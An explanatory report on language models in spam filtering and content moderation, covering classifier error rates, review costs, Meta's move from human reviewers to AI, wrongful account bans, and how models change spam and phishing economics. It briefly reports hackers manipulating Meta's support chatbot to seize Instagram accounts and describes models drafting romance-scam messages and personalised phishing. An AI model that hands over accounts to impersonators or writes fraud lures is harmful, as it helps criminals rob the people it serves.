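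Capping false positives lets more spam through. With an ordinary threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of good mail, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4 per cent and caught 93.8 per cent of the spam. The new method cut the false positives to 0.8 per cent, but also cut the spam caught to 87.5 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of spam caught fell from 88.7 to 56.4 per cent, which Bista and colleagues considered unusable. This happened because each model used only 10 or 11 different scores, so many emails shared each score and the threshold could only move in large steps. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o gave finer scores and raised the share caught to 73.2 per cent. The guarantee on false positives also fails when the good mail changes. A classifier calibrated on one archive to flag 1 per cent of good mail flagged 2.1 per cent in another.

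### What "human-level" means when people disagree

Comparing a machine's errors with those of trained moderators requires knowing the right answer, and moderators often disagree about it. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million actions from five years of public moderation logs in 24 Reddit communities. Moderators made contradictory decisions in about one case in seven. Nearly half of the disputed cases involved a bot, and when a person overruled a bot, it was nearly always to restore something the bot had removed. The logs end in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so these were older and simpler bots. Most of the communities discuss politics or other contentious subjects, where disagreement is probably more common than usual.

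Spam was disputed less often than average, while trolling and organised raids by outsiders were disputed more often. But people can't always classify a message from its text alone. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 messages and marked 802 "uncertain" because even experts couldn't decide without details such as the sender's address or where a link led. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) reports human labelling errors in public test sets, and points out that a conference invitation can be spam to one recipient and useful to another.

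Comparisons between models and people can also mislead when the model is scored against a majority vote and the people against each other. Suppose three annotators and a model are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two annotators agree on 82 per cent of posts. Their majority vote is right 97 per cent of the time, so the model agrees with it on 88 per cent of posts. The model seems better than the people, although it is no more accurate. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this kind of mismatch in tests of models that judge descriptions of computer code. On a matched comparison, people led overall on all three benchmarks.

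Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, had a senior colleague check the reviewers' work instead of using votes. They studied brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content the advertiser dislikes. They took 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in a dozen languages, about a third of them in English, with 500 for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Professional reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video and found that 823 belonged in the category in question. Six models received the video or still frames, along with the title, description, thumbnail and a transcript, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the video featured alcohol.

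The researchers measured each reviewer's precision, the share of flagged videos that deserved a flag, and recall, the share of videos deserving a flag that got one. F1 combines the two into a single number that is high only if both are high.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
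| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

Human reviewers cost 39 times as much as GPT-4o mini and about 35 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which tied for the best score among the models. The human reviewers scored 0.98 and Flash-Lite 0.91, but about one in eight of the videos that Flash-Lite flagged was harmless, compared with one in fifty for the human reviewers. Every model wrongly classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer". People made mistakes too, and one reviewer passed a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter that all six models correctly flagged.

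The scoring probably favoured the human reviewers somewhat. The senior colleague checked only a sample, so the reviewers' answers were presumably treated as correct for the rest, and any error there would have counted against the models. The researchers work for Zefr, which sells brand-safety services. Over half of the test videos belonged in the category, which is very unlike an ordinary stream of posts.

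### When bad posts are rare

If 2 per cent of a million posts are spam, a reviewer that judges 98 per cent of both spam and good posts correctly will catch 19,600 of the 20,000 spam posts and miss 400. It will also remove 2 per cent of the 980,000 good posts, which is another 19,600, so half the posts it removes will be legitimate.

If a share π of posts is spam and a reviewer removes a share s of the spam and a share f of the good posts, its precision is πs / (πs + (1 − π)f). When π is small, precision depends far more on f than on s. For only one removal in ten to be a mistake, the reviewer in the example would have to remove about 0.2 per cent of good posts instead of 2 per cent.

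Bista and colleagues measured the same effect with a BERT classifier that caught 99.6 per cent of spam and flagged 0.8 per cent of good mail. When they set the share of spam at 2 per cent, only 71 per cent of the flagged emails were spam. Their cap on false positives raised this to 78 per cent.

Newer and larger models have the same problem. Majumdar and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 on Bluesky posts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, with a third settling disagreements. Among posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful or adult, most of which did break a rule, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.88 and GPT-5.6 of 0.87. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, where only 2.7 per cent were unsafe, precision fell to 0.55 and 0.31. Gemini made roughly 18 correct flags and 15 wrong ones in that sample and missed 9 unsafe posts, so a few posts either way would change its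 result noticeably. It still did much better than Bluesky's own system, which made no wrong flags but found only 12 per cent of the unsafe posts. Neither model flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations. The study did not include spam, which the researchers thought would require data on activity across the platform to detect.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, studied 540,000 tweets labelled by native speakers, of which 0.29 per cent were hateful. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets, but only by also flagging a great many harmless ones, which were often merely rude. Smaller classifiers were no better at deciding whether a tweet was hateful, but they were good at ranking, with about half of the hateful tweets among the 3.2 per cent that scored highest. In a million tweets, a moderator who read only those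 would read 32,000 and find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. A site can therefore benefit a good deal from a classifier that isn't accurate enough to remove anything by itself.

### Tests on spam itself

Spam ought to be easier to judge than hate speech, since people agree about it more often. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* tested four models on about 175,000 scam texts and a set of ordinary conversations. GPT-5 missed 18.8 per cent of the scams, and its provider's interface blocked nearly 4 per cent because of swearing or other inappropriate content. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, did best. A model trained specifically on fraud wrongly flagged 60 per cent of the ordinary messages. All the models did badly on "wrong number" scams, which open with an innocent text and ask for nothing until the victim replies. The prompt was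 a single line without any rules, so a site that wrote careful instructions might get better results.

The table compares Llama's result with those from Bista and colleagues, before their cap on false positives, and from *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026). Figures are percentages.

| System | What it judged | Spam missed | Good messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Scam texts and ordinary chats | 6.9 | 0.5 |
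| Claude Sonnet 4 | Spam and phishing emails | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | Spam and phishing emails | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| BERT, trained on 26,000 emails | Spam and phishing emails | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | Summary data about emails | 2.0 | 38 |

Established spam filters typically keep both kinds of error below 1 per cent, according to *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*. In the table, only BERT, the small trained classifier, does so. But BERT may have learned some of the differences between the email archives instead of the signs of spam, since a simple program could tell which archive an email came from 97.7 per cent of the time. Much of the spam was also around twenty years old. Jev, which returns a choice and a confidence instead of text, was the most accurate of the four systems in its test, but none of them saw the emails' text. They received the sender's address, the subject line and such details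 as the number of spelling mistakes, so the poor result reflects the data more than the systems.

None of these tests includes spammers who rewrite their messages until the filter lets them through.

### What a review costs

*Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of using AI models to moderate messages that people attach to Ethereum transactions. Seven models each reviewed the same 1,000-byte message, roughly 170 words. Google's Gemma 3 27B was the cheapest at $0.0000347, or about $35 per million messages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most expensive at $0.00445, or about $4,450 per million. GPT-4.1 answered in 0.6 seconds on average and Claude Sonnet 4 in 13 seconds, a difference that matters if the writer is waiting for the post to appear.

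The low end of that range had not moved much by 2026. *CyberCane* (2026) gives $33 per million emails for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and $64 for Llama 3.3 70B. Malik and colleagues paid $15 per million decisions for Jev, whose inputs were very short. Detailed rules and pictures raise the price a great deal. Each run by Majumdar and colleagues covered 4,000 posts and cost $26 to $49 with Gemini 3.5 and $17 to $63 with GPT-5.6, or roughly $4,000 to $16,000 per million posts. A site can avoid the fee by running an open model itself. With Bluesky's full rules, Gemma 4 processed 49 posts a minute, or about 70,000 a day, and was nearly as accurate as Gemini 3.5.

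A person who takes 30 seconds per post at $20 an hour costs about $167,000 per million posts. Even the expensive models cost much less, and that saving is the strongest argument for machine review.

The full review cost r also includes the posts that the model sends to people. If the model costs m per post, and the site sends a share e of posts to people who cost h per post, then r = m + e × h. If the site sends 5 per cent, human review costs about 0.8 cents per post averaged over all posts, or $8,300 per million. That is well over a hundred times the cost of reading every post with Llama 3.3 70B, so a cheaper model would barely reduce r. To reduce it much, the site would have to send fewer posts to people, which means accepting more of the model's mistakes or finding a model that makes fewer.

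### Reviewing everything without an entry test

On the hypothetical forum with 1,000 genuine posts a day, the reviewer receives 2,000 messages a day with a CAPTCHA and 21,000 without one. At $64 per million messages, removing the CAPTCHA raises the model's daily bill from 13 cents to $1.34, a negligible increase. If the reviewer escalates 5 per cent of messages in both cases, the moderators' daily reading time rises from 50 minutes to almost nine hours.

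A reviewer that is wrong about 2 per cent of good posts removes 20 of them a day, with or without the CAPTCHA. Without it, those 20 are among 19,620 removals, so the reviewer's precision is 99.9 per cent, and a site that watched only that figure would wrongly conclude that its members were doing very well. Finding the 20 by reading every removed post would take moderators more than 160 hours of work a day, compared with about eight with the CAPTCHA. In practice the site would have to wait for complaints, which spammers can also make.

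The forum could make the reviewer stricter to compensate for the extra spam, but it would then remove more genuine posts. Bista and colleagues' figures for BERT, the best classifier in their test, give an idea of how many. When BERT was set to flag at most 1 per cent of good mail, it missed 0.5 per cent of spam and flagged 0.6 per cent of good mail. At those rates, the forum would let through 5 spam messages a day with a CAPTCHA and 100 without one, and would remove 6 genuine posts a day either way. To cut the 100 to 20, the forum would need the setting at which BERT missed only 0.1 per cent of spam. At that setting, BERT also flagged 5.2 per cent of good mail, so the forum would lose 52 genuine posts a day instead of 6.

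## What happened when large platforms moved review from people to machines

Large platforms have never had people read everything. Users of Meta's Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items every quarter, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Reviewing 100 billion items in a quarter, at 30 seconds each, would take about 1.6 million full-time moderators. For years, machines therefore screened content first, and people judged what the machines or other users flagged. In 2026 Meta began to shift that judging to large language models as well, while keeping its existing defences against bots.

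### Why machines took over spam first

Spam differs from most other abuse in how it spreads. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes it as content that bots or scripts publish, or that somebody posts through many accounts at once. Software can often detect this without interpreting the text of the post. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), rate limits stop an account from posting or doing other things too fast, matching software catches copies of items that Meta has already removed, and artificial intelligence then judges material that Meta hasn't seen before. Rate limits and matching do little against an insult that someone writes once, to one person, in words that might be a joke between friends.

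The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation. The table shows Facebook's removals in the EU from January to June 2025, before most of the shift to language models. The appeal percentages are approximate because some appeals concern earlier removals.

| Type of violation | Items removed | Removed automatically (%) | Appeals per 100 removals | Appeals that succeeded (%) |
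|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99 | 4 | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94 | 14 | 55 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.6 million | 54 | 24 | 54 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49 | 21 | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15 | 23 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11 | 18 | 16 |

Machines made 81 per cent of all removals on their own, but only 66 per cent of removals other than spam. Any overall figure for automated moderation therefore depends heavily on how much spam it includes. Spam's share of removals is even larger worldwide. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook removed 366 million items as spam in early 2025, down from 730 million the quarter before, and acted on 3.4 million for hateful content.

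Few people appealed against spam removals, presumably because bots don't appeal. But more than a quarter of the appeals succeeded, and Facebook put back about 106,000 items, more than in any other category in the table except nudity. So a site can automate spam removal almost completely and still annoy many genuine users. But the success rate of appeals doesn't simply follow the degree of automation, since appeals over fraud, where machines made about half the removals, succeeded as often as appeals over nudity, where machines made nearly all of them.

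### Meta hands over the harder decisions

Meta first used language models on the easy cases. In May 2025 it reported that the models were outperforming people in some policy areas. According to the American public radio station WYSU (2025), Meta was also using them to clear posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rule, which left reviewers more time for other posts.

Meta (2026) announced a larger change on 19 March 2026 in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, saying that more advanced systems would take over much of its enforcement "over the next few years". The company thought machines were better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic material, and to areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their tactics. It would deploy a system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors.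 Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of those contractors.

In early tests described in the announcement, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any review team had caught. When Meta tested a detector of fake shopping sites more broadly, views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7 per cent. Meta also described a hijacked account that the software recognised from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A person looking at any one of these would have seen nothing wrong. Machine review had an advantage here because it combined records about the account, not because it read posts better.

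There are reasons for the change besides money. Dupré (2026) writes in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that critics have called Sama, Meta's longtime moderation contractor in Africa, a sweatshop because of how it treated poorly paid staff who spent their days looking at disturbing material.

Meta then dismissed about 8,000 people in May, including some from the integrity teams that deal with abuse, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a blog post from APC, a network that campaigns on internet rights. Xinhua's *Meta reports higher Q2 revenue, lower net income* (2026) puts the cost of severance at $1.18 billion. The cuts went well beyond moderation, so only part of the total involves reviewers.

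heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report from June. According to that report, language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta and would handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of the year. APC overstates this as a plan to replace 90 per cent of Meta's moderation. In March Meta had planned to make the change over several years, but it was now due to be nearly complete in some areas by December. The newspaper's sources put the savings at billions of dollars. Meta denied that cost was the motive and cited quality.

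Some employees disagreed about the quality. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports one insider's complaint that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, with too little oversight for such a rapid change. Meta was also switching from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Both models had to learn Meta's rules partly from human reviewers' past decisions. If Meta employs fewer reviewers, it will have fewer new decisions to train the next model on, and those decisions matter most when a new kind of abuse appears.

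### What "13 per cent fewer mistakes" measures

Meta answered critics in June, July and November with the same two figures. In November it said that its systems on average make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10 per cent more actual violations. The 13 per cent appears to refer to false positives.

If human reviewers remove 1,000 posts and are wrong about 100 of them, the most natural reading of Meta's figures is that the model would wrongly remove 87 and correctly remove 990. About 92 per cent of its removals would then be right instead of 90 per cent, a worthwhile but small improvement. If the reviewers had been wrong about 300 of the 1,000, the same 13 per cent reduction in wrongful removals would leave the model wrong about 261, or roughly one removal in four. Meta gives no starting error rate, so nobody can tell which case is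 closer to the truth.

The model found 10 per cent more violations than the human reviewers. It can't have found more than all the violations, so if both judged the same posts, the reviewers must have found fewer than 91 per cent. If they found 60 per cent, the model found 66 per cent and missed about a third.

Both figures are averages, so they don't show whether the model does worse in some languages or on satire. They also give the wrongful removal of a comment the same weight as the loss of a business account, if they include accounts at all. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That is a sensible standard, but it suggests that the reviewers the models outperformed were less experienced. The document gives no sample sizes, and no error rates for the models or the reviewers.

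The figures may also have been several months old when Meta attributed them to "the latest tests" in November. Heise had reported the same numbers in June, when Meta was still moving from one model to another. New tests could have produced exactly the same averages.

Outsiders can't check Meta's test figures without the test data, but Meta has accepted outside checks of other numbers. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the accounting firm EY examined the company's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated under Meta's own criteria. A similar audit would confirm that the 13 per cent came from the test Meta describes, but not that the test was a good one.

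The better evidence is Meta's estimate of its precision, the share of removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff label a sample of removed items, sometimes with two people labelling each item and a third settling disagreements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram by the end of June 2026. So while models took over a large part of the reviewing, the share of removals that were wrong did not rise, and on Instagram it probably fell. This counts against the claim that the change made moderation worse overall.

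Meta's precision figure doesn't settle the matter, because it covers all of the company's systems together and leaves out the violations that stay up. A company can raise its precision by removing less. About one Facebook removal in eleven is still a mistake. Meta puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 per cent of everything people post, but 0.1 per cent of 100 billion items a quarter would be 100 million. Human reviewers also make many mistakes, but they seldom all start making the same one on the same day, as automated systems can. During a short period in late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

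To track violations that stay up, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks a rule. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in mid-2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both services, which Meta attributes to world events. Meta has also begun to use AI to help measure prevalence, so a type of post that its models fail to recognise could stay up and also be left out of the prevalence estimate.

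### Wrongful bans and appeals

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation into people who lost their accounts. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta replied that it would delete everything and that she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

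Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper raised. If so, the cases provide little evidence about the accuracy of language models, but they do provide some about appeals. Meta promises that under the new system people will make the final decision when someone appeals against a disabled account, yet Constantin describes an automated rejection in Hanson's case. When a refusal gives no reasons, the user can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

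Hackers have also exploited automated customer service. In May, Constantin reports, they used Meta's support chatbot to target 34,000 Instagram accounts. An attacker who can persuade a chatbot to hand over an existing account doesn't need to pass the tests on a sign-up form.

By November, Meta employees were also complaining, telling The Guardian that they worked in "skeleton teams". According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), some groups had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Employees also said that the software struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that it quickly removed legitimate posts, which users had few ways to get back.

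Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. The count depends on who reports to the group, so publicity alone could have raised it. Some employees suspected that an opaque system makes contentious political decisions easier to hide. Meta called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation baseless.

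The company's European figures for early 2025 give an older measure of the language problem. Facebook later restored 10.7 per cent of the posts and other unpaid items that it had removed automatically in English. The rate was 23.1 per cent in Italian, 20.6 in Spanish and 18.5 in German, but only 6.0 in Romanian and 5.9 in Slovenian. Eleven of the other 23 languages had higher rates than English and twelve had lower ones. A restored item is an error that somebody noticed and Meta accepted, so a low rate may mean good moderation or few complaints. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98 per cent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages, but it has published no error rates by language for the new models. APC is mainly concerned with South Asia, which the European figures don't cover.

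### The work that stays with people

People still write the rules, and Meta measures its machines against human reviewers' decisions. Before launching a new automated tool, Meta runs it for a while without letting it act, and reviewers check what it would have done to current posts. The company also continues to audit random samples of decisions by both machines and people.

In early 2025, people still reviewed every report of illegal content that Facebook received from users in the EU, except duplicates, which received the original decision. Facebook received about 654,000 of these reports in six months, and the median report took 9.2 hours. On Facebook and Instagram together, the median appeal by someone whose content or account Meta had restricted took 0.9 hours, which suggests that many of these appeals got less human attention, or none.

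Machines, like people, can also miss new abuse for some time. Dupré points to earlier reporting that Meta had left up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users reported them. User reports are supposed to catch what the software misses, but they help only if a person or machine examines them properly.

Some outside scrutiny comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions and which publishes recommendations. The Board has agreed to examine, for the first time, Meta's approach to disabling accounts. Meta says it has committed to carrying out, or exploring the feasibility of, 80 per cent of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, so that figure may include some it never carries out.

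### Reddit and X

Reddit's Rules Hub, which dates from August 2026 and was tested in more than 700 communities, lets each community's volunteer moderators decide whether a language model flags posts or removes them. Moderators can read the flags for a few weeks, then allow removals only under the rules that the model applies well. Errors also do less damage than on Facebook, where a wrongful ban can end a business. Someone who loses a post in one Reddit community keeps the account and can write to that community's moderators. Reddit can leave the choice to moderators because they already work unpaid, so it would save less money by replacing them.

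X, formerly Twitter, reduced its moderation staff in 2022, before language models were ready to take over. APC cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that the use of derogatory terms for gay men rose 58 per cent and for transgender people 62 per cent. X sued the group, and a court dismissed the case in March 2024. X had also reinstated suspended accounts, so the increase can't be attributed to the staff cuts alone. The example is still relevant to Meta, which in 2026 changed both the reviewer and the number of people available to correct it. A fall in quality could come from either change.

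### Removing accounts as well as posts

None of these companies tested what happens when a site relies on content review and drops its entry tests. Meta uses rate limits to stop bots and removes accounts on a very large scale, which reduces what its human and machine reviewers have to handle. In the first half of 2025 Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU, or about 600,000 a day, and machines made 97 per cent of those decisions. Nearly all the terminations fell under Meta's rules on account integrity, which cover fake accounts. All of these accounts had passed whatever checks Facebook makes at sign-up, and the number would presumably have been higher without those checks.

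Users appealed against terminations 3.8 million times, and Facebook restored about 862,000 accounts. That is less than 1 per cent of the accounts it closed, but about 4,800 a day.

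## How language models change what spam costs and earns

People keep opening fake Facebook accounts no matter how many Facebook closes, presumably because enough of the accounts pay for themselves. To make money, a spammer has to produce a message, deliver it, get it past filters, persuade a recipient to respond, and collect the payment. Language models make some of these steps much easier and hardly affect others, so their effect on spam depends on which steps were limiting spammers.

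### One customer in twelve million

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured most of this chain from inside Storm, a botnet (a network of infected home computers that criminals controlled remotely) used to send spam. Storm's operators sent orders through intermediary machines, and the researchers got eight of their own machines into that role. They changed some of the orders so that the spam linked to harmless copies of the advertised sites. The copies took no payment details, and the same people would have received the same amount of spam without the study.

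Over 26 days, the machines receiving commands through the researchers tried to send almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. About 10,500 people visited the copied shop, and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails. All but one wanted male-enhancement products. The attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails. This is close to the figure Motoyama and colleagues used to calculate when a CAPTCHA makes an email account unprofitable.

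Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5 per cent of the botnet, so the whole pharmacy business might have taken in $3.5 million a year. Spammers who advertised somebody else's pharmacy usually kept 40 to 50 per cent of each sale. On those terms, a spammer would have earned less than $1,400 from the 28 orders, while hiring a sender at $80 per million emails would have cost more than $25,000. The researchers therefore suspected that Storm's operators were sending the advertisements for themselves, using machines they had already infected. They warned against applying their rates to other campaigns. With only 28 sales, chance alone could have moved the total by a third.

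Delivery was a large part of the difficulty. Mail providers share lists of machines that send spam, and 81 per cent of the infected machines that reported back appeared on one such list. Machines that were not on the list when they received their orders but were added later were typically added within an hour and a half. This was part of the reason Storm needed a constant supply of newly infected computers, and better-written messages would not have changed that.

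Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in around $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of cost for each dollar earned, even though the cost estimate covers only the United States. A small increase in spammers' income can therefore come with a large cost to everyone else.

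### What a model changes

Spammers varied their messages long before language models. The Storm botnet filled the gaps in a template from lists of words, so every recipient got a slightly different email and a filter looking for exact copies would miss them. But the templates produced the same pitch each time and couldn't respond to anything the recipient had written.

This limitation helped to protect blogs. lars.ingebrigtsen.no's *The Commentaspamapocalypse Is Nigh!* describes blogs that receive about 50 spam comments a day between them, of which the filter Akismet lets through one every two months, or roughly one in 3,000. The blogger attributes this to spammers posting the same generic remarks on millions of sites, so Akismet has usually processed them before. Then a comment arrived that summarised one of the articles in flattering terms and linked to what looked like a scam site. Akismet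 had no earlier copy to compare it with, and a blogger checking comments by hand might have thought a real reader wrote it.

A spammer can also stage a conversation. Eden, in *Sneaky spam in conversational replies to blog posts*, reproduces three comments from April 2026 on an article about tracking friends' locations. One commenter sums up the article, another agrees and compares the uncertainty to checking casino promotions, and a third agrees with both. The middle comment contains the casino's address, without the "https" that would make it stand out. Eden was used to spam arriving in single comments, so the replies looked genuine at first. The comments came from one network address in the Philippines, exactly three minutes apart, a pattern that a program could detect without analyzing the text.

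Models make the biggest difference where the spam is a long conversation. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting scams, most of them survivors of trafficking. In these scams, a stranger befriends the victim online for weeks and then recommends a fraudulent investment. At one operation in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the roughly 300 staff spent their time starting conversations and building trust, largely from scripts. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said staff used ChatGPT every day. Staff pasted in victims' messages to get draft replies, and had it polish their own wording or translate their messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian. No interviewee described a scam that a model ran from beginning to end.

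To test whether a model could build trust on its own, the researchers had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, a person and a model, without telling them that either was a machine. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers installed the model's app, and four installed the person's. The volunteers also reported more trust in the model and sent it most of their messages. The comparison is imperfect, because the human partners recommended a different app and had only six hours of training. Professional scammers might have done better.

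### What a model leaves alone

In the romance scams, senior staff take over once the victim trusts the worker. They persuade the victim to invest, invent fees when the victim tries to withdraw money, run the false trading site and launder the proceeds. Insiders thought this stage too important to automate. Scammers also have expenses unrelated to writing. A copy of an investment site cost a little over $200, and the identity documents for setting up a profile often cost $70 to $100.

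Ordinary spammers also need something to sell and a way to take payment. In 2008, commission schemes provided both and took about half the revenue. A better-written email doesn't reduce that share or create demand for the product. About one in 375 of the people interested enough to visit Storm's pharmacy tried to buy something.

### Kingsbury's comments and applications

Kingsbury, who has moderated online discussions since about 2004, described in two 2025 essays how the new spam affects a moderator's work. Besides the comment that led from a programming interview to a cryptocurrency blog, Kingsbury received one that recalled spending an hour trying to get a clear picture of a red flower in the back garden, then recommended a game called Snow Rider 3D to anyone who needed a break from photography. Judging only by their style, Kingsbury was fairly sure that a model had written such comments,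 and thought that before 2023 a spammer would have had to pay a person a few cents for each. The moderator now has more spam to read and needs longer for each message, because it might come from a sincere reader who writes awkwardly. So cheaper generation also raises the review cost r when a person does the reviewing.

The other essay concerns a Mastodon server for about 600 members of a queer leather community. Applicants have to write a sentence or two about their connection to the community, and in almost six years only a handful of spammers had got through. Then an applicant called "mrfr" wrote about consent, power exchange and classic leather gear. Kingsbury noticed that the text read slightly like machine writing, but approved the account because some real applicants write the same way. A few hours later it posted an advertisement for a report on graphene batteries, with a link to Market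 Research Future, a firm that sells such reports.

Other administrators had received applications from "mrfr" too. The applicant claimed to enjoy cosy aesthetics when applying to a server for lovers of soft toys, and to want irony and existential reflection when applying to one with a nihilist theme. Kingsbury telephoned the firm and strongly suspected that it or a contractor was using a language model to run the campaign. In July the firm said it had stopped, but the same day an application arrived under a new name from one of the earlier network addresses. The sign-ups ended later that month, then began again on 27 November.

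A person could have written all these applications, but only after studying each server and seeing that its few members and attentive moderators made it a poor target. The written application worked as an entry test because writing one took more effort than a small server was worth to a spammer. A small server is worth no more to a spammer now, but language models have removed almost all of that effort. The administrators uncovered this campaign because the accounts shared a name, a link and a few network addresses. Kingsbury expected the next spammer to avoid those mistakes.

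### Between bulk mail and the hand-written lure

Kingsbury argues that spam settles at several levels of effort. At one level, spammers send identical Viagra advertisements, which filters catch easily, and make up for it in volume. At another, a criminal researches one victim and forges a message from a colleague. This gets through more often but takes so long that it is only worthwhile for a valuable target. Little spam falls in between, because people used to need nearly as long to write a moderately personal message as a very personal one. A language model can write moderately personal messages cheaply.

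Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent emails to about 7,700 people at a university during its regular training against phishing (emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password). To personalise the emails, a program searched the web for each person's address, and openly available models summarised the results, chose a plausible sender and wrote the message. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The table's costs for the hand-written emails are based on a wage of $20 an hour.

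| Type of email | Recipients who clicked (%) | Cost of writing one | Writing cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Generic, written by a model | 3.7 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Personalised by a model | 10.0 | 3 cents | 30 cents |
| Personalised by hand | 24.2 | $2.33 | $9.64 |

Using the model to write a generic email brought no benefit. The model was useful for personalising thousands of emails, at a cost that a bulk spammer could not afford but a password thief easily could. Generic emails still cost the least per click, but a thief with a fixed list of targets may want more clicks than they yield.

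The headline comparison, in which personalising nearly triples the click rate, overstates the benefit of personalising. Only people about whom the search had found something received the personalised emails, and these people also clicked more often than others on the model's generic email. Depending on how much about them was public, between 5.6 and 7.6 per cent clicked on the generic email, compared with 6.3 to 12.7 per cent for the personalised one. On either comparison, each additional click cost the attacker between about 50 cents and a dollar. The university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, but this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it separately.

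Few real attackers seem to have worked at this middle level so far. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared targeted phishing emails that people had reported with emails that models wrote from victims' social media posts. Models rated the reported emails 8.6 per cent for personalisation and the generated ones 75 to 92 per cent.

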